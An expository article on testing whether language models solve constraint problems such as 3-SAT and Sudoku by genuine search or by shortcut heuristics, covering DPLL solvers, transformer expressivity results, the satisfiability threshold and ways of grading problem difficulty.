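# Testing whether language models search or use shortcuts with problems of known inference depth

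## Constraint problems, search and shortcuts

A language model can answer a reasoning problem correctly by carrying out the required inference step by step, or by using a shortcut, a visible feature of the problem that correlates with the right answer on easy cases. The answer looks the same either way. To tell which method a model used, researchers generate problems that require a known amount of inference and test how accurately the model answers as that amount increases.

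Most of the problems in these tests are constraint satisfaction problems. Each consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints on how the values combine. A solution gives every variable a value so that every constraint holds. In Sudoku, for example, the variables are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid a repeated digit in any row, column or box. A program can generate such problems without limit, check a proposed solution almost instantly, and count the steps a known algorithm needs to find a solution.

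The most studied example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which every variable is either true or false and the constraints are clauses. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The clause (a ∨ ¬b), read "a or not b", rules out only the case where a is false and b is true. A formula is a collection of clauses. It is satisfiable if at least one assignment of true and false to the variables meets every clause, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Each clause has two literals in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT. Known algorithms solve any 2-SAT formula in polynomial time, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Hecher, Fichte and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, contrast this theoretical hardness with the success of modern solvers, which handle a wide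 variety of practical problems efficiently.

An experimenter can ask a model for a bare verdict, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", or for a witness, meaning an assignment that anyone can check. A correct witness is stronger evidence than a correct verdict because it is harder to guess. If half the formulas in a test are satisfiable, blind guessing gets half the verdicts right. A random assignment satisfies a given three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all 85 clauses of a random formula about once in 85,000 tries. An unsatisfiable formula has no witness, so the evidence has to be an argument that rules out every assignment.

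### Two small formulas

Take the formula

(a) (¬a ∨ b) (¬b ∨ c)

The clause (a) has a single literal, so a must be true. That makes ¬a false, so (¬a ∨ b) can hold only if b is true. Then (¬b ∨ c) forces c to be true. Filling in values that the constraints force, without guessing, is called propagation, and it alone solves this formula. If the chain continued with (¬c ∨ d) and so on for a thousand clauses, each step would depend on the one before, but no step would involve a choice.

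Now take

(a ∨ b) (a ∨ ¬b) (¬a ∨ c) (¬a ∨ ¬c)

Every clause here has two literals that could still be true, so propagation cannot start without an assumed value for one of the variables. If a is true, (¬a ∨ c) forces c to be true and (¬a ∨ ¬c) forces it to be false, which is a contradiction. If a is false, (a ∨ b) forces b to be true and (a ∨ ¬b) forces it to be false, which is also a contradiction. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. Search means trying a value, following its consequences, and going back to try another if they contradict a constraint.

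So a problem's length doesn't determine whether it needs search. The search in this example is shallow because the formula is 2-SAT. With two literals per clause, an assumption that propagates without contradiction never needs revisiting, because propagation satisfies every clause it touches and leaves the others unchanged. With three literals per clause, one literal can be false without forcing the value of either of the others. The solver then has to make another assumption while keeping the first, and a contradiction may appear only after many such assumptions.

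A local heuristic, by contrast, picks an answer from features visible at once, such as clause counts, without following any consequences. This can work well on the chain formula. Each clause contains a literal without a negation sign, so setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, however long the chain. A model that did this would produce a correct witness for a thousand-step problem without any inference. An experimenter can block this shortcut by swapping some variables with their negations throughout. In the four-clause formula, each variable appears as often plain as negated, so counting literals doesn't help, and a rule such as "few clauses, so probably satisfiable" gives the wrong answer.

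### How a backtracking solver works

The standard search procedure for SAT is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*, by Davis, Logemann and Loveland, described it in 1962 as a program for an IBM 704 computer. In modern terms, it works as follows.

1. Propagate. As long as some unsatisfied clause has only one literal left that could be true, make that literal true.
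2. If some clause now has only false literals, the solver has met a conflict. It undoes its work back to the latest guess whose other value it has not yet tried, switches to that value, and returns to step 1. If no such guess remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.
3. If every variable has a value and no clause fails, the formula is satisfiable and the assignment is a witness.
4. Otherwise, pick a variable without a value, guess one, record the alternative, and return to step 1.

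Davis and colleagues kept the untried alternatives on magnetic tape and read back the most recently written one first. The guess in step 4 relies on what they called the splitting rule: a formula is inconsistent exactly when it is inconsistent both with the chosen variable set to true and with it set to false. DPLL is sound and complete, meaning that it always reaches a verdict, given enough time, and that the verdict is always correct.

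Its weakness is that it forgets. After undoing a guess, the solver may run into the same contradiction again in another part of the search. Modern solvers fix this with clause learning, which Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, illustrate with a six-clause formula. With the variables renamed, it is

(r ∨ q ∨ ¬s) (r ∨ ¬t) (s ∨ t ∨ u) (¬u ∨ ¬v) (p ∨ ¬u ∨ ¬w) (v ∨ w)

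Suppose the solver has guessed, in this order, that p, q and r are false. Propagation makes s and t false, then u true, then v and w false, which violates the clause (v ∨ w). Plain DPLL would set r to true and continue. A clause-learning solver instead traces the conflict back through the clauses that caused it. It finds that having u true and p false is enough to cause the conflict, whatever the values of q and r. It adds the clause (¬u ∨ p) to the formula, undoes the guesses about r and q, and immediately sets u to false. The new clause follows logically from the old ones, so it removes no solutions, and it keeps the solver from trying u true with p false again.

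Solvers also use heuristics, chiefly to choose which variable to guess next. Davis and colleagues already suspected that this choice could be critical to the length of the computation. Such a heuristic affects only how long the search takes, because the solver still works out the consequences of every guess. The shortcuts at issue in tests of language models replace that work.

### What written steps add

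Whether a language model could run such a procedure depends partly on its architecture. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers and then output one token, a word or piece of a word. Each token gets the same number of layers, however hard the question. But the new token joins the input for the next pass, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can store a result and build on it. Practitioners call these written steps a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain before it answers.

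Without written intermediate steps, a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that may include gates that take a majority vote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of steps, measured against the input length n. A transformer gains little from a number of steps proportional to log n. With a number proportional to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. With a number polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The paper's constructions assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer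 combines information from different positions in the text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain that a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in a single pass, and that writing out T steps raises this limit to about T. They tested this by training transformers on synthetic tasks. On three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, such as composing a long list of permutations, models that didn't write out steps needed a very large number of layers or failed altogether. Models that wrote out steps succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

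*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably compose two functions when their domain is large enough. An example is finding the profession of John's mother from a list of people's mothers and a list of people's professions. A full list of professions for n people, with n possible professions, carries n log n bits of information. A layer with H attention heads of dimension d and p bits of precision can pass at most H(d+1)p bits to the position where the answer must appear. If that is less than n log n, the layer must get some queries wrong. For 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits, typical of a mid-sized model, this starts at around 5,300 people.

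A second result from Peng and colleagues bears on the two formulas above. If a widely believed conjecture about memory (L ≠ NL) is true, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot solve 2-SAT on large enough inputs without written steps. The same holds for deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one point to another. So a model that answers at once cannot carry out long propagation, even when the problem requires no search.

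It is less clear how much these limits matter at ordinary sizes. The conjectures remain unproven, and the limits may apply only at very large sizes. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a version for many layers that needs no conjecture. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, this result only applies to prompts of about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

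Kurtulush tested three models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found the pattern we would expect if serial depth limited their performance. On school arithmetic problems of two to eight steps, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23% when it had to answer directly and 91% when it could write out its steps. Direct-answer accuracy fell steadily as the number of serial steps rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly flat. On multiple-choice science questions, written steps made almost no difference.

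### A transformer that solves 3-SAT, and copies that learned to

3-SAT is thought to be harder than anything in P, so a polynomial number of written steps should not always be enough, though an exponential number is. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed a seven-layer transformer that decides any 3-SAT formula of up to p variables by writing out the guesses, deductions and backtracking of a DPLL search. Each pass checks all the clauses in parallel, so the length of the text depends on the search and not on the number of clauses. In the worst case the model writes p·2^(p+1) steps, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the formulas they tried, it never needed more than 8p·2^(0.08p) steps, or roughly 485 for 20 variables, because propagation eliminated most of the guesses. They set the weights with a computer program, without training, and the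 model classified every test formula correctly.

This shows that a transformer can search, but not that trained models do. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that such results imply one could hard-code a transformer to simulate a computation, but leave open whether any training process would find the right weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of the theory, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still describes relating the theory to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

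Pan and colleagues trained small models (70 and 160 million parameters) on 500,000 written-out searches each, using formulas with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables. On new formulas in the same size range, the models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time, even when the formulas came from a different random distribution. Accuracy dropped drastically on formulas with more variables than those in training.

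The researchers also checked whether every token followed the rules of the search, and found errors that checking only the verdicts would have missed. In one combination of training and test data, 99.8% of verdicts were right but only 86% of the written searches were valid throughout, so nearly one formula in seven got a correct verdict from a faulty search.

### What to expect as problems get deeper

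The way accuracy changes as problems get harder might show whether a model is using inference or shortcuts, even if accuracy on easy problems cannot. To test this, researchers can raise the inference depth, the amount of dependent reasoning a problem requires, and compare the results with what each explanation predicts.

| The model relies on | Accuracy as depth grows | Length of written work | Effect of a larger token budget |
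|---|---|---|---|
| A local heuristic | Falls to chance once the visible feature stops tracking the answer | Need not follow depth | None |
| Sound search | Holds until the budget runs out | Rises with depth | Moves the breaking point to deeper problems |
| Search with occasional errors | Declines gradually | Rises with depth | Helps if the model uses it to catch errors |

The gradual decline in the last row comes from errors accumulating over the steps. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and nothing corrects it, then a chain of k steps comes out right with probability (1−ε)^k. An error rate of 1% gives 90% accuracy at 10 steps, 37% at 100 and practically zero at 1,000. On a yes-or-no question, accuracy levels off near 50% instead, because a search that has gone wrong still produces an answer that may be right by chance. Peng and colleagues note a related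 effect in language models generally, where one wrong token can lead to a series of further errors. The formula is a rough guide to the shape of the decline, since real errors are probably not independent and a model that rereads its work may repair some of them.

Real curves are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A sound searcher can fail suddenly when it hits its token limit. If each added variable doubles the number of search steps, doubling the token limit lets the model handle exactly one more variable, and the drop in accuracy looks much like the collapse of a heuristic. Even propagation needs enough tokens to write out its steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that, for one simplified type of transformer, the number of written steps needed to decide whether a path connects two points must grow faster than the number of links in the network. A heuristic's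 accuracy can also decline gradually if the feature it relies on slowly becomes less informative. Accuracy alone therefore rarely shows whether a model is searching or using a heuristic. An experimenter also needs to know how much the model wrote, whether it reached its token limit, and which visible features still indicated the answer.

### Memorised answers and memorised procedures

The test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Fixed public benchmarks are especially prone to it. Kurtulush concedes that contamination may explain why the models in that study scored 82 to 95% on the science questions without writing any steps. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how much computation the questions need.

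Generating new problems almost entirely removes this worry. Pan and colleagues estimate that more than 10⁵⁶ 3-SAT formulas are possible with just six variables at the clause counts they used. That is too many for any model to have stored the answers, and their 500,000 training examples covered a negligible share.

A model could well have stored the method, though. Textbooks describe DPLL, and the small models of Pan and colleagues learned theirs from worked examples. A model that correctly carries out a memorised procedure on a new formula has still done the required inference. But success on a fresh problem doesn't show that the model would have found the procedure itself, or that it can apply the procedure beyond the sizes it has practised on. Fresh problems also don't rule out shortcuts tied to the generator. If every formula comes from the same random process, a model can learn that process's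 statistical regularities and apply them to new formulas.

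## Why random constraint problems are hardest near a threshold

Most experimenters who want formulas that require search generate them at random and control one number, the clause density. To generate a random 3-SAT formula, they fix the number of variables n and the number of clauses m, then build each clause by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. The clause density α is m/n, so a formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has a density of 4.27.

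Before we add any clauses, all 2^n assignments are solutions. Each clause we add rules out the eighth of all assignments that make its three literals false, though earlier clauses may have already ruled out some of these. No clause can bring a solution back, so eventually one removes the last solution and the formula stays unsatisfiable. In large random formulas this happens at nearly the same density every time, about 4.27 clauses per variable, called the satisfiability threshold, so almost all large formulas below it are satisfiable and almost all above it are unsatisfiable.

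### The first experiments

Programs often solve typical examples of NP-complete problems easily. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) looked for the hard ones. One of their test problems was to find a closed route that visits every node of a network exactly once. They generated 20 random networks at each setting and ran a backtracking search on them. As the average number of links per node rose, the chance that a route existed jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 within a narrow range, and search effort peaked in the same range.

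Cheeseman and colleagues found the same pattern when they coloured the nodes of a network so that no two linked nodes shared a colour. On the hard examples, the solver sometimes backtracked to its first choice. They attributed this "thrashing" to the large number of near-solutions, which look like solutions until the assignment is almost complete.

Their evidence on SAT was weaker. They saw a peak, but they found they could create hard SAT formulas only by translating hard colouring problems into clauses. A year later, *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) showed that random formulas could be hard too, if every clause had three literals and the density was right. Their solver, a version of DPLL, needed the most work at a density of about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. Formulas with far fewer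 or far more clauses took little work. Researchers call this the easy-hard-easy pattern.

### A simple bound on the threshold

A short calculation shows that the threshold cannot lie above 5.19. Take any one assignment. A random clause rules it out with probability 1/8. The assignment therefore satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

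2^n · (7/8)^(αn) = [2 · (7/8)^α]^n

The probability that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions. If the quantity in square brackets is below 1, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the probability. That quantity equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19.

The true threshold is lower because a tiny minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, which raise the average. At a density of 4.5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10⁴⁰ solutions on average, yet almost every such formula has none.

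Solutions bunch together because some variables in a solution can typically be changed without breaking any clause. Changing a variable breaks a clause only if that variable supplied the clause's only true literal. Of the seven patterns of true and false that satisfy a clause, three have exactly one true literal, so each variable supplies the only true literal in 3α/7 clauses on average. At the threshold that is about 1.8 clauses, and the chance that a variable has no such clauses is e^(−1.83), or 16%. In a formula with 1,000 variables, one solution therefore typically has about 160 others that differ from it in a single variable, and each of those has neighbours of its own.

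The expected count also includes rare formulas, such as those in which most variables are almost never negated. In *Typical random 3-SAT formulae and the satisfiability threshold*, Dubois, Boufkhad and Mandler got closer to the true threshold by considering only formulas with typical structure.

### What mathematicians have proved

The figure 4.27 comes from experiments and from a calculation by the physicists Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina, who used a method from the study of disordered magnets. The method has given correct answers wherever mathematicians have been able to check it, but no one has proved that it works in general.

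Even the existence of a fixed threshold was hard to prove. Gamarnik (2026) recounts the history in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes sharp as formulas grow, but his theorem allowed its location to keep changing with the number of variables. Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou (2013), in *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold*, located the threshold up to an error that vanishes as clauses get wider. Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, removed this error by proving that the threshold exists and has the value physicists predicted. Their proof applies only to clause widths above some unspecified constant, so it doesn't cover 3-SAT.

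In 2026, Carenini, and shortly afterwards an internal OpenAI model, proved that random SAT has a fixed threshold for every clause width of three or more. The proofs don't give the threshold's value, so 4.27 is still an estimate for 3-SAT.

### Small formulas blur the threshold

All of these theorems describe what happens as n goes to infinity. With 10 variables and 42 clauses, the density is 4.2, just below the threshold, and the expected number of solutions is

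2^10 · (7/8)^42 ≈ 3.8

With an average of 3.8 solutions, some formulas can have none while others have a dozen. The bound from the previous calculation is also much weaker for 10 variables. It guarantees that at least 99% of formulas are unsatisfiable only from 87 clauses upwards, a density of 8.7, whereas for 1,000 variables the same guarantee starts at a density of 5.23.

Formulas with 10 variables can be satisfiable or unsatisfiable over a wide range of densities. Eight clauses are enough for a contradiction if they contain the same three variables in all eight combinations of signs, which is a density of 0.8 clauses per variable. A single assignment satisfies 840 of the 960 possible clauses, so a satisfiable formula can have a density as high as 84. Both cases are extremely rare in random samples, but between these densities the probability that a formula is satisfiable falls gradually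 as density rises.

The drop sharpens slowly as the number of variables, n, grows. The argument that Gamarnik presents implies that the spread in the density at which a random 3-SAT formula loses its last solution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6). At that rate, halving the spread would take 64 times as many variables, although the true rate may be faster. Pan and colleagues trained their small transformers on formulas with 6 to 15 variables, and at that size "near the threshold" covers a broad range of densities.

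### Why solvers slow down near the threshold

The later a backtracking solver finds a contradiction after a wrong guess, the more work it takes to undo that guess. If a contradiction appears within five further guesses, the solver has at most 32 combinations to rule out, but if it takes 20, there may be about a million.

At low density, wrong guesses are rare. Most variables can take either value without eliminating every solution, so the solver can often guess its way to a witness with little backtracking. At high density most guesses are wrong, but the solver finds out quickly because there are so many clauses to violate. Suppose it has set 10 of 100 variables at random. The expected number of clauses with two false literals and one unset variable, each of which forces a value, is

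m · 3 · (1/10)² · (9/10) · (1/4) = 0.00675m

That gives 1.4 forced values at a density of 2, 2.9 at the threshold and 6.8 at a density of 10. Each forced value shortens other clauses and can force further values, so a solver reaches a contradiction after relatively few guesses in a dense formula. Real solvers use better rules for choosing variables, but density has the same effect.

Problems are hardest near the threshold because solutions are scarce enough that the solver often guesses wrong, but the clauses are still too sparse to expose the error early.

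Frozen variables make this worse. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution of a satisfiable formula, and the set of frozen variables is called the backbone. Guessing the wrong value for a frozen variable eliminates every solution. If the solver does this early, it has to search everything below that guess before it can correct it.

The backbone also explains how a formula becomes unsatisfiable. As Gamarnik explains, a new clause eliminates the last solutions exactly when all three of its variables are frozen to the values that make the clause false. If f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/2n)³. That is one chance in 8,000 when a tenth of the variables are frozen and one in 64 when half are, at which point a few dozen more clauses will probably make the formula unsatisfiable.

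The arrangement of the solutions also affects how hard a formula is. According to the physicists' picture, the solutions of a large formula near the threshold fall into many separate clusters. A solver can move between solutions within a cluster by changing a few variables at a time, but to reach another cluster it must change a large share of them together. It can easily give some variables values from one cluster and others values from another, which leaves a partial assignment that violates no clause but doesn't extend to any solution.

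The rigorous evidence for clusters is better for wide clauses than for 3-SAT. *Core* assignments are partial assignments whose existence implies clusters. *On the Satisfiability Threshold and Clustering of Solutions of Random 3-SAT Formulas* (2007) notes that they exist below the threshold when clauses have more than eight literals. For 3-SAT, the paper proves that non-trivial cores almost surely do not exist at densities of 4.453 or higher. Whether they exist just below the threshold, where physicists expect the clusters, remains open.

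### The peak depends on the solver

Most of the early experiments used backtracking search, so the peak in difficulty could have come from the method rather than the formulas. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues (2003), in *Random 3-SAT*, compared three solvers that work in very different ways. GRASP is a DPLL solver with clause learning. CPLEX is a commercial optimiser that treats the formula as a system of inequalities over whole numbers. CUDD builds a compact diagram of every solution and checks whether it is empty. They tried densities from 0 to 15, with at least 100 formulas at each point, and measured how the median running time grew as they added variables at a fixed density.

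GRASP's running time switched from polynomial to exponential growth at a density of about 3.8, well before the threshold. The exponent kept rising until about 4.26 and then fell. CPLEX's running time switched near 3, and CUDD's switched somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, with no peak near the threshold. The density at which formulas become hard to solve therefore depends partly on the solver, unlike the satisfiability threshold, which is a property of the formulas.

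Coarfa and colleagues also argue that "easy-hard-easy" is misleading even for GRASP and CPLEX, and prefer "easy-hard-less-hard". The earlier experiments fixed the number of variables and varied the density. At a fixed size, a very dense formula takes less work than one at the threshold. But as the number of variables grows, the work at any fixed density above the threshold grows exponentially.

This has been proved for solvers based on DPLL, a large family. Resolution is a rule that takes one clause containing a variable and another containing its negation, removes both, and combines what remains. For example, it derives (w ∨ ¬u) from (v ∨ w) and (¬u ∨ ¬v). Every DPLL run that ends in "unsatisfiable" corresponds to a resolution proof, so the run can't take fewer steps than the shortest such proof allows. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random 3-SAT formulas well above the threshold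 almost always need resolution proofs of exponential length. Coarfa and colleagues give 5.2 as the density above which this result applies.

Proofs of unsatisfiability get shorter as the density rises. Beame and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* that one version of DPLL refutes dense formulas in about 2^(an/α) time, where n is the number of variables, α is the density, and a is a constant. The time is still exponential in n, but doubling the density halves the exponent, which can make an infeasible search quick at practical sizes.

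### Easy problems with thresholds of their own

Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has its hard cases around a critical value like this one, and that problems in P have no such transition, or have one only at a bounded size. They reported that 2-SAT had no phase boundary, which fit the conjecture. Chvátal and Reed soon proved that random 2-SAT does have a sharp threshold, at a density of exactly 1, although algorithms solve 2-SAT in linear time at any density (Cook and Mitchell, 1997).

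Distinguishing between kinds of transition might save the idea. Monasson and colleagues (1999), in *Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'*, proposed that search takes polynomial time when the transition is continuous and exponential time when it is discontinuous. In 2-SAT the backbone grows gradually from nothing as the density passes the threshold, whereas in 3-SAT a large backbone appears abruptly.

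Random XOR formulas are a counterexample to this as a general rule. An XOR constraint such as a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1 requires an odd number of its variables to be true, and one with 0 on the right requires an even number. Random formulas with three variables per constraint have a threshold at about 0.918 constraints per variable, with the same abrupt transition and clustered solutions as 3-SAT. But each constraint is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so one can add two equations to cancel the variables they share:

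a ⊕ b ⊕ c = 1 
a ⊕ b ⊕ d = 0 
sum: c ⊕ d = 1

Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves a system of XOR equations by adding them together to eliminate variables until it finds a solution or reaches the contradiction 0 = 1. It needs roughly n³ operations for n variables, whatever the density. If one rewrites each three-variable equation as four ordinary clauses, a DPLL solver can take exponential time, because resolution has no short way to add long equations.

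| Random problem | Upper bound from the expected number of solutions | Actual threshold | Time for the best practical method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | 2.41 | 1 | Linear |
| XOR with three variables | 1 | About 0.918 | Polynomial |
| 3-SAT | 5.19 | About 4.27 | Exponential |

A sharp threshold and clustered solutions make a problem hard for methods that guess values and follow the consequences, but a better method may still solve it easily if the problem has other structure to exploit. Nobody has found such structure in random 3-SAT, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

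The worst-case theory is also unsettled. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case, by finding a subexponential-time algorithm. Even if the proof holds, it has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any formula a computer could store.

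### Density and the difficulty of a single formula

Density is still a useful control, partly because it can reveal the answer. Someone who answers "satisfiable" for every large formula at a density of 2 and "unsatisfiable" for every one at 8 will almost always be right just by counting clauses. At the threshold, this shortcut does no better than chance. Researchers have tested language models on formulas from both sides of the threshold for this reason, and because solvers need more effort near the threshold.

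The theory, though, only supports claims about typical large formulas and known algorithms, not about how many steps a particular formula requires. If we add to a random formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses the eight clauses that contain a, b and c in every combination of signs, the density rises only from 4.27 to 4.35. But a solver that starts with a and b now finishes after four conflicts, however hard the original formula was.

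A hard formula can just as easily have a low density. If we declare 300 more variables that appear in none of the original 427 clauses, the density falls to about 1.07, but solving the formula requires the same search.

Random generators occasionally produce such mismatches by chance. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, found that some formulas from regions where problems are usually easy are extraordinarily hard. An experimenter who labels formulas by density would mislabel these as easy. To know how much inference a formula takes, one has to measure it directly, for instance by running a solver on it and counting the conflicts.

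## Grading a problem by the inference it requires

Clause density describes a population of random formulas, so researchers describe a single problem with a grade, a measure of the inference needed to solve it. The number of conflicts is one grade. The table lists five more, applied to two small formulas from earlier: the chain (a) (¬a ∨ b) (¬b ∨ c), which propagation solves, and the unsatisfiable formula (a ∨ b) (a ∨ ¬b) (¬a ∨ c) (¬a ∨ ¬c), which requires a guess.

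| Grade | Chain | Four-clause formula | What the grade leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of propagation before any guess | 3 | 0 | All work after propagation stalls |
| Guesses | 0 | 1 | The propagation between guesses |
| Nesting, the most guesses in force at once | 0 | 1 | How many guesses there are at each level |
| Conflicts | 0 | 2 | Long deductions that meet no contradiction |
| Steps in the shortest resolution proof of unsatisfiability | No such proof | 3 | The effort of finding the proof |
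| Size of the smallest backdoor | None needed | 1 variable | The effort of finding the backdoor |

Each round of propagation simultaneously fills in every value that the constraints currently force. The number of rounds is therefore the number of steps that must happen in sequence, not the total number of steps. For example, a thousand separate single-literal clauses and a chain of a thousand clauses both set a thousand variables, but the separate clauses take one round and the chain takes a thousand. Path-finding tests use a similar grade, lookahead, which counts rounds of breadth-first search.

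Logic-grid puzzles are usually graded by the number of conflicts a solver encounters. The numbers of guesses and conflicts depend partly on luck. A solver that guesses right every time solves any satisfiable formula without a conflict, so a fair grade has to average over many runs with random choices. Lucky guesses can't eliminate conflicts on an unsatisfiable formula, because the solver has to rule out both values of every variable it guesses.

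Nesting matters because a solver that makes ten guesses may drop each one before making the next or hold all ten at once. If the solver needs to hold only one guess at a time, it can try every value of every variable, propagate, and fix the opposite value whenever it meets a contradiction. Each pass over the n variables takes at most 2n trials and fixes at least one variable, so the solver finishes within 2n² trials, or 20,000 for 100 variables. With ten nested guesses, the solver can reach 2⁹ = 512 dead ends before it settles the first guess. Solver designers call the one-level method failed literal propagation. Henz and Truong, in *SUDOKUSAT*, study it as a way to assess difficult Sudoku puzzles quickly.

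### Resolution proofs

Resolution merges two clauses by cancelling a variable that only one of them negates. This is sound because, whichever value the variable has, one of the two clauses needs another true literal. Three steps refute the four-clause formula:

1. (a ∨ b) and (a ∨ ¬b) give (a).
2. (¬a ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬c) give (¬a).
3. (a) and (¬a) give the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies.

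No shorter refutation exists. If we drop any one of the four clauses, the other three are satisfiable, so a proof has to use all four, and combining four clauses into one takes at least three steps. The proof also follows the DPLL search in reverse. Step 1 corresponds to the conflict when a is false, step 2 to the conflict when a is true, and step 3 to the guess about a that split the search into those two cases.

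A proof's length is its number of steps. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest series in which each step needs the result of the one before. Here the depth is 2, because steps 1 and 2 don't depend on each other.

The length of the shortest proof doesn't depend on the order in which a solver picks variables, whereas a count of guesses or conflicts does. But it is hard to calculate, and a solver's run gives only an upper bound. Satisfiable formulas have no refutation, but we can still use the length of the shortest proof that a particular variable must be true.

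### Backdoors

In *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, Williams, Gomes and Selman proposed grading a problem by how many variables must be set before the rest becomes easy. Their definition uses a sub-solver, a fast procedure such as propagation that either solves a problem or stops without an answer. A set of variables is a backdoor if some choice of values for them lets the sub-solver find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if every choice lets the sub-solver either find a solution or show that none exists with those values. Only the strong version applies to unsatisfiable formulas. In the four-clause formula, the variable a alone is a strong backdoor for propagation, since either value leads to a contradiction.

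Backdoors can be very small. In one logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables, researchers found a backdoor of 12. Someone who knew which 12 would need to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of values, but there are about 2 × 10³⁷ possible sets of 12 variables. *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, a survey from 2011, therefore treats finding a backdoor and using it as two separate problems. Williams, Gomes and Selman proved that trying larger and larger sets still beats brute force if the backdoor is small enough, but the grade does not include the work of finding the backdoor.

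Backdoors are easy to confuse with the backbone, the set of frozen variables. The backbone depends only on the formula's solutions, while a backdoor also depends on the sub-solver. For example, a sub-solver that is a complete algorithm for 2-SAT can solve the four-clause formula without any guesses.

### Sudoku techniques and guesses

We can use Sudoku to compare these grades with one another and with human experience. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so the clues determine the value of every empty cell. Players have named many of the rules for finding those values.

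Sudoku beginners start by looking for naked singles and hidden singles. A naked single is a cell that only one digit fits, such as the last empty cell in a row. A hidden single is a digit that fits only one cell of a row, column or box, even if that cell could also take other digits.

Harder Sudoku techniques usually eliminate possibilities without filling a cell. In naked twins, two cells in a row can each hold only 2 or 8, so no other cell in that row can hold either digit. In an X-wing, two columns can each hold an 8 only in row 4 or row 5. The 8s for both rows must be in those columns, so no other cell in either row can hold an 8.

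Programs use such rules to grade puzzles. Sudoku Explainer includes more than 20 techniques and assigns each a rating, with hidden singles at 1.2 and naked singles at 2.3. A puzzle's grade is the rating of the hardest technique it requires, regardless of how often that technique is needed. Pelánek (2014) notes in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* that such ratings usually come from the programmer's own experience.

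Pelánek suggests that many advanced techniques are shortcuts for search. Naked twins, for example, replaces a guess and its refutation with a single step. Without it, we could try a 2 in another cell of the row and find that each twin is left with only 8, which would put two 8s in the row.

Pelánek therefore graded puzzles without a list of advanced techniques. When singles run out, the program counts how many singles are needed to refute every wrong digit in each empty cell. It fills in the cell with the lowest total, called the refutation score, and carries on. The puzzle's grade is the sum of these scores, averaged over 30 runs. Whenever singles ran out in a puzzle from Pelánek's collection, the program could settle at least one cell this way, so it never needed a guess inside another guess.

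When players run out of techniques, they guess by trial and error, which Sudoku players call Nishio. Computer solvers do the same, and their guesses are easy to count. In *Nerd Sniped*, t-dillon, who wrote a fast solver called tdoku, explains that a choice counts as a guess only if the cell still has another possible digit. In the *Tdoku* benchmark of about 49,000 puzzles that Sudoku Explainer rates 11 or higher, tdoku made 65 guesses per puzzle on average, and the other eleven solvers made between 100 and 200. Researchers who train small networks on Sudoku use counts like these to select hard puzzles.

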